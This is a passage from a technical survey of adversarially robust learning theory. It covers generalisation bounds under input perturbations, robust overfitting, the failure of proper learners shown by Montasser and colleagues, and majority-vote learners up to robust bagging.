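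CIFAR-10 has m = 50,000 colour training images of 32 × 32 pixels, so d = 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072. The usual attack radius is r = 8/255 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If each coordinate has a root-mean-square value of 0.5, the standard bounds on Rad(F) and the added terms with the factor 1/2 are as follows.

| Constraint on w | Ordinary term | Added by perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm at most W | 0.124 W | 0.0039 W |
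| ℓ1 norm at most W | 0.0093 W | 0.00007 W |

Perturbations add about 3% in the first row and less than 1% in the second. The Euclidean norm of an image grows like √d, so the ordinary term contains the factor √d as well as the perturbation term. The dimension matters more when inputs have a bounded Euclidean norm. The two rows describe different classes. A vector with equal coordinates and Euclidean norm W has ℓ1 norm 55W, so the ℓ1 constraint helps only if some good classifier relies on few pixels.

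Yin and colleagues proved a matching lower bound. If the ℓp norm of w is at most W and 1/p + 1/q = 1, then under ℓ∞ attack

Rad(F̃) ≥ max{ Rad(F), c·rW·d^(1/q)/√m }

for a universal constant c. The proof by Awasthi and colleagues, which covers other attack norms too, rests on a symmetry. Reversing all the signs σ_i and replacing w by −w leaves the expectation unchanged but turns −r v‖w‖_* into +r v‖w‖_*. Averaging the two expressions cancels this term and leaves at least Rad(F). A similar average cancels w·u and leaves the other part of the lower bound. The upper bound is therefore correct up to a constant factor.

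The lower bound is on the complexity of F̃ and need not hold for the loss class, because contraction only bounds the loss class's complexity from above. For example, if r ≥ 1 and pixel values lie between 0 and 1, then |w·x| ≤ r‖w‖_1, so no worst margin is positive. The robust ramp loss is then 1 for every w and every example, so the loss class has complexity 0 even though Rad(F̃) grows with r.

### Bounds for neural networks

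Proofs for ordinary networks proceed layer by layer, fixing the outputs of the earlier layers on the m training inputs and then analysing the next layer on those fixed vectors. Under attack, the worst z in U(x_i) depends on all the weights, so changing the last layer also changes the inputs to the first layer.

One can avoid this by replacing the robust loss with a function that is never smaller and has no inner maximisation. Yin and colleagues did so for networks with one hidden layer, using a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem whose optimum bounds the damage an attack can do. If the absolute values of the first layer's weights sum to at most b₁, and b₂ limits a norm of the second layer, the perturbation term in their bound is 2r b₁b₂/(γ√m). This term does not depend explicitly on d. The result is a valid upper bound on the robust risk, but it contains the training average of the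 relaxed loss, not of the robust loss. If the relaxation is loose, this average can be large even for a network that is robust on every training example. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) object in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that such bounds do not control the gap between robust training loss and robust test loss.

Xiao and colleagues bound the robust loss directly, using covering numbers. A ζ-cover of a class of functions is a finite set of functions such that every member of the class is within distance ζ of one of them. The covering number is the size of the smallest ζ-cover. Dudley's integral, a form of chaining, converts covering numbers into a bound on Rademacher complexity.

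Their central lemma compares two networks on one example. Let g₁ and g₂ be the ordinary losses of the networks as functions of z, with maxima over U(x) at z₁ and z₂, and suppose that g₁(z₁) ≥ g₂(z₂). Since g₂(z₂) ≥ g₂(z₁),

g₁(z₁) − g₂(z₂) ≤ g₁(z₁) − g₂(z₁).

The robust losses of two networks at x differ by no more than their ordinary losses do at some point of U(x), which need not be identified. Networks with similar weights have similar outputs throughout U(x), so a cover of the set of weight matrices gives a cover of the robust losses.

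For Euclidean attacks on networks of depth l and width k with a 1-Lipschitz loss and activation, this yields a complexity of order

(B + r) · k · √(l log l) · M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_l / √m,

where B bounds the norm of the inputs and M_j the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared weights) of layer j. For ℓ∞ attacks there is a further factor √d, and B becomes the largest pixel value. With pixel values up to 1, raising r from 0 to 8/255 increases this bound by only 3%. Xiao and colleagues also give a lower bound with the same product of norms but without the factors for depth and width, so it is open whether those factors are necessary.

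The product of norms makes the bound useless as a numerical guarantee. Xiao and colleagues report values above 10⁹ for VGG networks (a family of image classifiers) trained on CIFAR-10, but a bound on an error rate is informative only below 1. Since the bound falls as 1/√m, reducing it to 1 would require a training set at least 10¹⁸ times larger, with the norms unchanged.

Bounds based on counting parameters avoid the product of norms but are little better. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, study networks with bounded weights and the activation max(0, t). Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by it does not change the network's function. Each of the N hidden units thus has one redundant parameter, and the covering number for networks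 with P parameters is of order ζ^−(P−N) instead of ζ^−P. Distances here are uniform over all inputs, so the bound extends to adversarial training.

The saving is small in a typical network. With 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output, P is 4,075,001 and N is 2,000, so the exponent falls by 0.05%. The exponent is still 81 times the number of CIFAR-10 training images, so a complexity term of order √((P − N)/m) would be about 9. Deng and colleagues also prove that the exponent P − N is optimal for a fixed architecture, so a finer count in the uniform norm cannot make the bound useful.

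*Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) uses covering numbers to derive a bound for networks whose layers are modelled on the steps of an optimisation algorithm. The bound depends explicitly on the number of layers. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a bound that depends on the covering number of the space of examples instead of the number of parameters. That helps if the data occupy a small region, but covering the full cube of 3,072 pixel values with ℓ∞ balls of radius 1/4 takes 2^3072 balls.

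PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to a network that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q, and they depend on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from a prior distribution over the weights. *S2O* (2026) uses them to motivate a training method. These bounds can be informative. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Mustafa and colleagues on non-vacuous bounds for the adversarial risk of such random networks. However, these bounds do not automatically cover the single deterministic network that adversarial training returns.

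Measured gaps do not follow the formulas closely either. *Concave Certificates* (2026) reports that, in adversarial training on 1,000 MNIST images, the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with network depth and width. The gap was larger with 196 input coordinates than with 3,136. Yin and colleagues had found that the gap grew with dimension for linear classifiers on the same data set.

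### A Gaussian mixture that separates ordinary from robust learning

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning sometimes needs more data than standard learning. Upper bounds as loose as those above cannot show this. The paper uses the Gaussian mixture mentioned earlier for halfspaces, in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x is yθ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in each of d coordinates. The centre θ has Euclidean norm √d, and s is a small constant times d^(1/4).

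A single example (x, y) is enough for ordinary learning if the classifier uses the weight vector w = yx, which equals θ plus noise. On a fresh example, the margin of w is about ‖θ‖² = d, and its largest random part is about s²√d, which is a small constant times d. So with high probability, the classifier errs on at most 1% of new examples.

The same w is not robust. An ℓ∞ attack of radius r lowers the margin by r‖w‖_1, and the noise in w alone contributes about s·d, or order d^(5/4), to ‖w‖_1. For a constant r and large d, the reduction exceeds the margin. Averaging y_i x_i over m examples divides the noise in w by √m, so the noise then lowers the margin by order r·d^(5/4)/√m, which is smaller than d once m is of order r²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice for a robust error of 1% when r lies between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.

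They also prove that no learning algorithm does much better. If θ is a standard Gaussian vector and m is at most a constant times r²√d/log d, every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. A classifier that ignores its input achieves 1/2. The lower bound covers all classifiers, and its proof uses only one perturbation vector per class, so the bound holds even if the adversary does not adapt to the classifier.

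The separation depends on the distribution. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate of x is +1 or −1 and agrees with the corresponding coordinate of yθ slightly more often than not. Again, one example suffices for ordinary learning, and linear classifiers need many more for robust learning. But a classifier that first replaces each coordinate with its sign needs no extra data, because a perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change a sign. For the Gaussian model, *Robust Alignment* (2026) derives an estimator that closes the gap using on the order of √d additional unlabelled examples.

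None of this contradicts the guarantee of Hanneke and Shaeiri that robust and ordinary learning have the same worst-case sample complexity up to constants. That guarantee is distribution-free, like the uniform convergence bound for halfspaces, and at constant accuracy it allows a sample of order d, far more than the roughly √d that robust learning of the mixture needs.

The linear Rademacher bound is also compatible with the separation. Inputs from the mixture have norms of order d^(3/4), while the unit vector along θ has margins of about √d. Dividing the ordinary complexity term by the margin gives a term of order d^(1/4)/√m, which is small once m is well above √d. The perturbations add only a term of order r/√m. The bound therefore requires about √d examples with or without an adversary, and the separation arises because ordinary learning can succeed with far fewer examples than the bound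 requires.

### Robust overfitting

Large gaps between robust training and test error also appear on real images. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that fitted the training set even under attack, but its test accuracy was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% on unperturbed images. On MNIST, robust training and test errors stayed close.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that as the gap widens during adversarial training, robust test error can get worse. Networks trained in the standard way usually keep improving on test data even after they fit the training set perfectly. Under adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, the robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% while the robust training loss kept falling. Rice et al. call this robust overfitting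 and observed it on four data sets.

| Data set | Attack | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest errors are slightly optimistic, because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose the best checkpoint. With early stopping, plain adversarial training still matched TRADES, a newer method with a reported error of 43.4%. Smoother learning-rate schedules, weight penalties and data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Only additional unlabelled data sometimes did better, though its results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

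Later work has reduced the gap but not closed it. The best results that Xiao and colleagues cite are about 80% robust accuracy in training and 60% in testing. In their own experiments, an adversarially trained VGG-19 network had a robust error of 0.02% on the CIFAR-10 training set and 58.92% on the test set. Its test error without an attack was 26.34%, compared with 10.45% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

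They attribute part of the difference to larger weights, because adversarial training produced larger products of weight norms, relative to the margin, than ordinary training did across their VGG experiments. Stronger weight decay shrank the norms and the gap but also made the training data harder to fit. This evidence is correlational. They also compare the robust bound with an ordinary bound that has no width factor, but the difference between the bounds may reflect the proofs more than the learning problems.

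Label noise is another explanation, which *Does Order Matter* (2026) works out for regression with squared loss. Suppose the labels contain noise of variance s², and a function f with Lipschitz constant λ fits the training data with a mean squared error of s² − e. An attack of radius r changes each prediction by at most λr, so the robust training error is at most (√(s² − e) + λr)². No function can have a test error below s², so the robust gap is positive whenever λr < s − √(s² − e). For example, if s² = 0.25, the training error is 0.09 and λr = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

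*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that adversarial training of a two-layer transformer can drive the robust training loss towards zero and still give a small robust test error. The result requires a suitable relation between the signal-to-noise ratio and the size of the perturbations, and it fails when the perturbations are too large.

Robust overfitting shows that uniform convergence has not set in at these sample sizes, since the trained VGG-19 network belongs to its class and has a gap of 58.9 percentage points. This is consistent with a distribution-free guarantee, which ensures an excess robust risk below ε only when m is at least of order VC dimension divided by ε. For networks of the kind Deng and colleagues study, known lower bounds on the VC dimension are of order P·l·log(P/l), which is many times larger than 50,000 when P is in the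 millions. Moreover, Hanneke and Shaeiri's guarantee applies to votes over exact robust ERMs, whereas Rice and colleagues trained single networks by gradient descent.

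## Why every rule that stays inside the class can fail

If the VC dimension v of the robust loss class is infinite, uniform convergence fails, and for some classes H no rule, including robust ERM, can reliably find a good classifier in H. Montasser and colleagues proved this in 2019 by building a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly PAC learn, even when some classifier in the class has zero robust risk.

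### Two inputs and four classifiers

Let x₁ and x₂ be two inputs whose perturbation sets are disjoint, such as two separate balls of equal radius. Let a and a′ be points in U(x₁), and b and b′ points in U(x₂), with all six points distinct. The class has four classifiers, each of which outputs +1 everywhere except at points specific to that classifier.

| Classifier | Points labelled −1 | Robust loss on (x₁, +1) | Robust loss on (x₂, +1) |
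|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | none | 0 | 0 |
| h₁₀ | a | 1 | 0 |
| h₀₁ | b | 0 | 1 |
| h₁₁ | a′ and b′ | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns contain all four patterns of zeros and ones, so the loss class shatters the two examples. The class itself shatters no pair of points, because that would require two classifiers that both label the first point −1, one with labels (−1, −1) and one with (−1, +1), and no two of the four classifiers share a −1 point. Since a receives both labels, the VC dimension is exactly 1. All four classifiers label x₁ and x₂ correctly, so they have the same ordinary loss on this sample.

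The construction extends to m inputs with disjoint perturbation sets. The class now has one classifier for each string of m bits. Whenever the i-th bit is 1, the classifier assigns −1 to a point in U(x_i) that no other classifier labels −1. By the same argument d is still 1, but the loss class shatters all m examples, so v is at least m.

Half of the 2^m strings have a 1 in any given position, so each U(x_i) must contain 2^(m−1) private points. For m = 20 inputs, that is 524,288 points per set. A ball in ℝⁿ can hold any number of such points, but if each perturbation set has at most k points, the construction works only for m up to about log₂ k. This agrees with the upper bound on v of order d·log k for finite perturbation sets.

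### The lower bound for proper learners

A large v alone does not make every proper rule fail. The class just described contains the constant classifier +1, and a learner could return it without looking at the data whenever all labels are +1. Montasser and colleagues therefore remove it, along with most of the other classifiers. They start from 3m inputs and keep only the classifiers whose strings have exactly m ones. Each remaining classifier has robust loss 1 on exactly m of the 3m inputs, and the class contains one classifier for each choice of those m inputs.

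The data distribution is uniform over 2m of the 3m inputs, all with label +1. One classifier in the class, the one that fails on exactly the other m inputs, has zero robust risk. The learner may be given the class, the perturbation map and the rest of this set-up, but not which 2m inputs the distribution uses.

Suppose that somebody picks the 2m inputs at random and that the learner's m draws reveal s of them, where s is at most m. The learner must return a classifier that fails on m inputs, and it does best to choose one whose failures all lie on unseen inputs. Each of the 3m − s unseen inputs belongs to the distribution with probability

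(2m − s)/(3m − s) ≥ 1/2.

On average, then, at least m/2 of the failures fall on the 2m inputs that count toward the risk, so the expected robust risk is at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4.

With m = 2 there are six inputs and 15 classifiers. If the two draws are x₁ and x₂, robust ERM returns one of the six classifiers that fail on two of the other four inputs. One of these six has robust risk 0, four have 1/4 and one has 1/2. They cannot be told apart from the sample, and their average robust risk is 1/4.

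Since the average over all choices of the 2m inputs is at least 1/4, each learner has at least one choice on which its expected risk is that high. Let p be the probability, for that distribution, that the robust risk exceeds 1/8. The risk never exceeds 1, so

1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8,

which gives p ≥ 1/7. This is the form in which Montasser and colleagues state the bound. (No classifier in this class has a risk above 1/2 on these distributions, and using 1/2 in place of 1 improves the bound to p ≥ 1/3.)

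The proof's only assumption about the learner is that its output belongs to the class, so the result applies to robust ERM with any tie-breaking rule, the minimiser of any surrogate loss over the class, and regularised or randomised versions of these.

### One class for all sample sizes

For a fixed m, enough data removes the difficulty. The class has fewer than 2^(3m) members, so by the bound for finite classes, robust ERM needs a sample that grows only linearly in m. To build a single class for which no sample size is enough, Montasser and colleagues combine the constructions for m = 1, 2, 3, .... Block m has its own 3m inputs and a family H_m built on them, and all perturbation sets are disjoint, both within and across blocks.

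The plain union of these families would be easy to learn on the hard distributions. A member of H₅ has no private points in block 7, so it would output +1 throughout that block and have zero robust loss there. Montasser and colleagues prevent this by changing every classifier in H_m so that it also assigns −1 to the unperturbed inputs of all the other blocks. It then has robust loss 1 on every positive example outside its own block, so a learner facing a hard distribution on block m gains nothing by choosing a classifier from another family.

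The combined class still has VC dimension 1. To shatter a pair of points, a class needs at least two classifiers that label each point −1. Only one classifier labels a given private point −1, so neither point can be private. Points that are neither private nor unperturbed inputs of a block always get the label +1, so both points must be unperturbed inputs. Every classifier gives two such inputs the same label if they are from the same block, and no classifier labels both +1 if they are from different blocks, so no pair can be shattered.

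For every proper learner and every m, there is a robustly realizable distribution on which the learner, given m examples, has robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. No finite sample size is therefore enough for a proper learner to achieve ε = 1/8 with δ below 1/7, so the proper sample complexity is infinite.

However, the hard distribution changes with m. Each such distribution has only 2m inputs, so robust ERM finds the perfect classifier once all of them have appeared, which takes about 1,200 draws on average for m = 100. But no single sample size, fixed in advance, is enough for all distributions. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* summarises the theorem as saying that proper learners cannot converge towards the optimal classifier even with arbitrary amounts of data, which is right for the worst case over distributions but not for each of these distributions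 separately.

A variant of the construction makes robust ERM fail on a single fixed distribution. Let the data be uniform on the bottom edge of the unit square, always with label +1, and let the adversary move a data point vertically to any height in the square. Give each finite set F of points on the bottom edge its own height above 0, which is possible because an interval has as many finite subsets as points. The classifier h_F assigns −1 to every point at that height, except those directly above the points of F, and +1 to everything else. The class consists of all the h_F and the constant classifier +1. No two classifiers in the class assign −1 to the same point, so d = 1.

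Given a sample, robust ERM may return the h_F whose set F is the set of observed inputs. This classifier has empirical robust risk 0 but true robust risk 1, because a fresh input falls in a finite set with probability zero. This holds for every sample size, although the constant classifier has zero robust risk. Robust ERM with this tie-breaking rule is therefore not even statistically consistent, whereas breaking ties in favour of the constant classifier gives zero robust risk at every sample size.

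### Uniform convergence is sufficient but not necessary

The combined class is still learnable, because Montasser and colleagues also proved that for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map, some improper learner succeeds. Leaving the class helps on the hard distributions because no two members of H_m err at the same point, so a majority vote over any three of them outputs +1 throughout block m.

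For robust learning, then, one has the chain

uniform convergence ⇒ every robust ERM succeeds ⇒ some proper rule succeeds ⇒ some rule succeeds,

and uniform convergence is sufficient for learning without being necessary. The combined class shows that the last arrow does not reverse. The class on the unit square shows that the middle one does not reverse either, at least in the realizable setting. Let the adversary leave all points above the bottom edge unchanged. A proper learner can return the constant classifier +1 unless the sample contains a negative example. If it does, exactly one h_F labels that example −1, and the learner returns it. The rule goes wrong only if negative examples have a total probability above ε and none appears, so log(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. Yet the robust ERM described above fails on the same class.

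Montasser and colleagues report that all the earlier proofs of robust generalisation they knew of relied on uniform convergence, for either the robust loss or a surrogate. Such proofs apply only when minimisation inside the class is good enough for the given class and perturbation map.

In ordinary binary classification, all four conditions in the chain are equivalent to d being finite. The lower-bound argument cannot produce an infinite gap there, because a classifier errs on a positive example x only by labelling x itself −1. If, for every choice of m inputs out of 3m positive ones, a class has a classifier that errs on exactly those m, then it contains every labelling of the 3m inputs with exactly m negatives, so its VC dimension is at least m. In the robust setting, private points allow a class of VC dimension 1 to produce the same patterns of error.

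Even without an adversary, proper learners can do worse than improper ones. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, note that the argument above can be adapted to prove that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid ERM's extra factor of log(1/ε). They also cite a closer parallel in classification with infinitely many labels, where Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) found that some learnable classes have no proper learner. In that setting, a classifier can have a private label, much as it has private points here.

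### Halfspaces at bounded distance from the origin

The classifiers in the 2019 construction are artificial, since each labels only isolated points differently from their surroundings. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* proves the same failure for a familiar class, but with artificial perturbation sets. For fixed W > 0 and n ≥ 2, let H_W be the class of halfspaces in ℝⁿ whose boundary passes within distance W of the origin. The bound W acts similarly to a regularisation term in practical training.

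The proof starts from a sphere around the origin with a radius W′ slightly larger than W. The boundary of every halfspace in H_W cuts through this sphere, so every halfspace in the class labels some part of the sphere +1. That part can be very small. Consider a halfspace whose boundary touches the inner sphere of radius W at one point and whose positive side faces outwards. If W′ = (1 + β)W, its positive part on the outer sphere is a cap containing the points within distance

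W·√(2β(1 + β))

of the cap's centre. As β goes to 0 the caps shrink, and any desired number M of disjoint caps fits on the sphere. One then divides the whole sphere into M regions, each containing one cap, by assigning every point to the nearest cap centre and merging any surplus regions.

The regions now replace the private points. Every halfspace in H_W labels some point in at least one region +1, and for each region, some halfspace in H_W labels points +1 in that region and no other.

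Let M be the number of ways to choose m indices out of 3m, and assign one region to each choice. The perturbation set of x_i is the union of all regions whose choice includes i, and every example has the label −1. A halfspace that is +1 anywhere in a region fails on all m examples in the corresponding choice. Every member of H_W therefore fails on at least m of the 3m examples, and for each choice some member fails on exactly those m. The same counting as before then gives a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Different values of m use spheres of different radii, so one perturbation map works for all sample sizes.

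In the plane, with W = 1 and W′ = 1.01, each cap spans about 16 degrees and 22 of them fit on the circle. This is enough for m = 2, which needs 15 regions. Each of the six perturbation sets consists of five of these 15 regions, and an adversary can move an input from any of the five to any other. The number of regions rises quickly with m, reaching about 4 × 10⁸¹ for m = 100. In the plane, the two radii would then have to differ by a relative amount of roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁶³. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* calls these sets combinatorial and unlikely to represent any practical kind of perturbation.

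The proof also depends on the bound W. Without it, the class would contain halfspaces whose boundary lies beyond the sphere, and one of these labels the whole sphere −1 and is robust on every example. The argument therefore does not cover the class of all halfspaces. It also does not conflict with the earlier result that v is at most n + 1 for halfspaces, because that result assumes that every perturbation set is a translate of one symmetric convex set.

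### Norm balls and common classes

Montasser and colleagues use balls of one fixed radius, so ordinary perturbation sets do not guarantee that proper learning works. Nor does the trouble depend on a particular radius. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* gives a version on the real line in which each classifier has, near every input x_j on which it should fail, a whole sequence of private points

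x_j + r/p, x_j + r/p², x_j + r/p³, …

where p is a prime number that belongs to this classifier alone. Powers of different primes are never equal, so no two classifiers share a private point and the VC dimension stays at 1. The sequence converges to x_j, so the classifier fails on x_j under balls of every positive radius. Comparing the learner with the best classifier under somewhat larger balls does not help either, since both radii give the same robust losses.

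Neither this construction nor the one for bounded halfspaces shows that proper learning fails for a commonly used class under norm balls of a fixed radius. Proper learning succeeds for halfspaces under these perturbations, by the bound on v. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper and improper learning differ for any neural network architecture of interest.

An infinite gap is impossible for a fixed architecture with the activation max(0, t) and ℓ∞ balls. The condition that some z in the ball gets the wrong label consists of polynomial inequalities in the weights, x and z, preceded by "there exists z". A theorem of Tarski gives an equivalent condition without z, and a class defined by a fixed set of polynomial inequalities with finitely many parameters has finite VC dimension. So v is finite and robust ERM succeeds with enough data. But the bounds from this argument are very large,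 and a large finite gap remains possible.

Montasser presents the 2019 theorem as a theoretical counterpart of the gap between robust training and test error in adversarially trained networks. The theorem makes it conceivable that part of this gap comes from restricting the learner to a single network. But the constructions use classifiers or perturbation sets unlike those in image classification, so they are not evidence that trained networks fail for this reason.

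### Conditions under which proper learning works

A finite v is enough for proper robust learning, but it can be hard to verify for a given class and perturbation map. Hanneke and Shaeiri found in 2026 a condition on H alone that works for every perturbation map in the realizable setting. It uses the projection number, which Bousquet and colleagues had introduced to study ordinary proper learning. This is the smallest integer k ≥ 2 with the following property: for every finite collection of classifiers from H, repeats allowed, some single member of H agrees with their majority vote at every point where fewer than a fraction 1/k of them dissent. If k is finite, some proper learner succeeds with a sample of order

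(k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner trains robust ERMs on many subsets of the sample, then replaces their vote with the member of H that the definition supplies. Suppose this member errs at some z in U(x), where (x, y) is an example left out of training. Then at least a fraction 1/k of the robust ERMs also err at z, since otherwise the member would have to agree with a correct majority there. A robust ERM trained on a subset containing (x, y) never errs at z. A counting argument based on the Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that only about k·d·log k examples in a sample can have such a z.

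Both classes on which proper learning fails have an infinite projection number, as they must. Among any K different members of H_m in the combined class, at most one outputs −1 at each point of block m. Once K exceeds k, the definition therefore requires some member of H to be +1 throughout the block, but none is. Likewise, a vote over many halfspaces with disjoint caps is −1 on the whole sphere, and at most one of them disagrees at each point, but no halfspace in H_W is −1 on the whole sphere.

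A finite projection number is not necessary. The combined class has an infinite projection number, but because d = 1, ordinary ERM learns it when U(x) contains only x. A finite v takes the perturbation map into account, but it is not necessary either, since the class on the unit square has an infinite v and still has a proper learner in the realizable setting. An exact condition would have to depend on H and U jointly, and none is known. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* leaves the search for one to future work and questions whether natural joint conditions on H and U can be found.

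Learners that may output predictors outside the class do better. In 2022 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro used a possibly infinite graph to define a measure of the pair (H, U) that determines exactly which pairs are robustly learnable. Montasser has since proved that this measure is at most of order d for every perturbation map. Because the measure is also finite for the combined class, it cannot be used to identify the pairs that a proper learner can robustly learn.

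## Majority votes over robust ERMs

A majority vote over any three members of H_m, the family on which proper learners fail, makes no robust errors, because no two members err at the same point. An adversary can fool a vote on (x, y) only at a point of U(x) where at least half of the members err together, so the vote can still be robustly correct when every member errs somewhere in U(x). The robust risk of any majority vote is at most twice the average robust risk of its members, because whenever the vote errs at some z in U(x), at least half of the members have robust loss 1 on that example.

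In most classes, the errors of different classifiers overlap more than in H_m, so a learner has to use the training data to choose classifiers whose errors do not coincide.

### Boosting and the dual VC dimension

Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that a suitable vote exists for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map. Their learner has four steps in the realizable setting.

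1. Run robust ERM on every subset of k training examples, where k is of order d. This gives a finite pool of classifiers.
2. Replace each training example with all its perturbations, each carrying the example's label. There may be infinitely many, but two perturbations on which exactly the same classifiers in the pool err are interchangeable, so one of each kind is enough.
3. Run a boosting algorithm on this finite set. Boosting builds an accurate vote out of weak classifiers by repeatedly shifting weight onto the points that the earlier ones got wrong.
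4. Keep a small random selection of the boosted classifiers and output their majority vote.

Boosting works only if, for every weighting of the perturbations, the pool contains a classifier with weighted error clearly below 1/2. By ordinary PAC theory, for any weighting there are k perturbations such that every member of H that is right on all k has weighted error below 1/3. These k perturbations come from at most k training examples. Robust ERM run on those examples returns a classifier that is right on all their perturbations, so the pool contains a classifier with weighted error below 1/3. After boosting, at least 5/9 of the classifiers are right on any given perturbation of a training example.

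The fourth step depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers swapped. A set of classifiers is shattered in the dual sense if, for each of its subsets, some point gets the label −1 from exactly the classifiers in that subset. The largest such set has size d*. No two classifiers in H_m label the same point −1, so d* = 1. For halfspaces, d* is of the same order as d. In general d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, and some classes attain this bound.

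The dual dimension d* bounds the number of classifiers a vote needs. If we draw on the order of d*/τ² classifiers at random from any distribution over classifiers, then with high probability the fraction that output +1 differs from its expected value by less than τ at every point simultaneously. This is uniform convergence with the roles of points and classifiers swapped. The guarantee must cover all points at once because the adversary may choose from infinitely many. With τ = 1/18, a majority of 5/9 stays above 1/2, so on the order of d* classifiers can replace the boosted sequence.

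The final vote depends on only about d·d* of the m training examples, since each of its roughly d* members comes from a subset of size k. A compression bound then controls the robust risk. Suppose that s examples determine a classifier and that it makes no robust error on the sample. There are at most m^s ways to choose these s examples in order, and the remaining m − s examples are an independent test of each resulting classifier. A union bound gives a robust risk of order (s·log m + log(1/δ))/m. With s = d·d*, the sample complexity is of order

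(d·d*/ε)·log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

For a class with d = 10, d* can be as large as 2,047, so this bound may be thousands of times larger than the ordinary one. Computation is a bigger problem, since running robust ERM on every 10-element subset of 1,000 examples already takes about 2.6 × 10²³ calls.

### The global one-inclusion graph

It was unclear whether the problem requires the factor d* in the sample size or whether the factor only comes from the proof. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, approached this question by constructing a learner that is close to optimal for each pair of a class and a perturbation map.

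They started from the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced for ordinary learning. Its vertices are the labelings that H produces on n given points, and an edge joins two labelings that differ at a single point. The edges can be directed so that at most d of them leave any vertex. The learner predicts the last point's label from the labels of the other n − 1. If both labels are possible, the two candidate labelings form an edge, and the learner picks the labeling the edge points to. It errs only when the edge leaves the true labeling, so if each point is held out in turn, the learner errs on at most d of the n. For thresholds on a line, the n + 1 labelings form a path, and directing every edge the same way along it leaves at most one outgoing edge per vertex.

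Under attack, the learner receives a perturbation z instead of x. A graph built around z changes with z, so the predictions at two points of the same U(x) may disagree. The 2022 construction uses one graph for all inputs. Its vertices are all the datasets of n labelled examples that some member of H classifies robustly. If two datasets share n − 1 examples and their remaining examples have opposite labels, an edge joins them for each z that lies in both remaining examples' perturbation sets. Once the edges are directed, the learner's expected robust risk with n − 1 training examples is at most k/n, where k is the largest number of examples in any one dataset that have at least one outgoing edge. With the best choice of directions and 2n − 1 training examples, the worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with n.

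The same graph defines a dimension g. It is the largest n for which some finite subgraph, however its edges are directed, contains a dataset with outgoing edges at n/3 or more of its examples. The pair (H, U) is robustly learnable exactly when g is finite, and the realizable sample complexity lies between g/ε and (g/ε)·log²(g/ε), up to constants. These bounds do not make the learner efficient to compute, because the graph has a vertex for every robustly realizable dataset of size n.

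Montasser and colleagues also showed why the graph has to use the whole perturbation map. They call a learner local if it has access to U(x) only for the training examples, as is the case for robust ERM, the 2019 learner and adversarial training. In their counterexample, each triple of inputs contains a point that every classifier labels +1, a point that every classifier labels −1, and a third point z that the class can label either way. For each triple, U is chosen at random to put z in the perturbation set of either the positive or the negative point. A learner with access to all of U can determine the correct label of every z without training data. A local learner can do no better than chance at labelling z in triples absent from its sample, and for some choice of U its expected robust risk is at least 1/6. The class has infinite VC dimension, so this does not rule out good local learners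 for classes of finite d.

### Bootstrap bagging

Bagging, a standard heuristic that Breiman introduced in 1996, turned out to be such a learner. It trains one method on many random resamples of the data and takes a vote among the resulting predictors. Larsen, in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging ERM attains the optimal realizable rate in ordinary learning. Hanneke had first reached that rate in 2016 with a more elaborate scheme of subsamples.

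In August 2026 Montasser proved the corresponding result for robust ERM. Given m training examples, the learner repeats the following N times: pick a length t at random between m/4 and m − 1, draw t examples with replacement from the first t, and run robust ERM on the draw. It outputs the majority vote. With N of order d* + log(1/δ), the vote has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a robust risk of order

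(d + log(1/δ))/m

for every realizable distribution, every perturbation map and every deterministic robust ERM. The dual dimension affects only the number of calls and no longer the number of examples.

The proof turns on the order of a supremum and an expectation. Let ĥ_S be the robust ERM trained on a random sample S, and compare

A = E over (x, y) of [ sup over z in U(x) of Pr_S( ĥ_S(z) ≠ y ) ],

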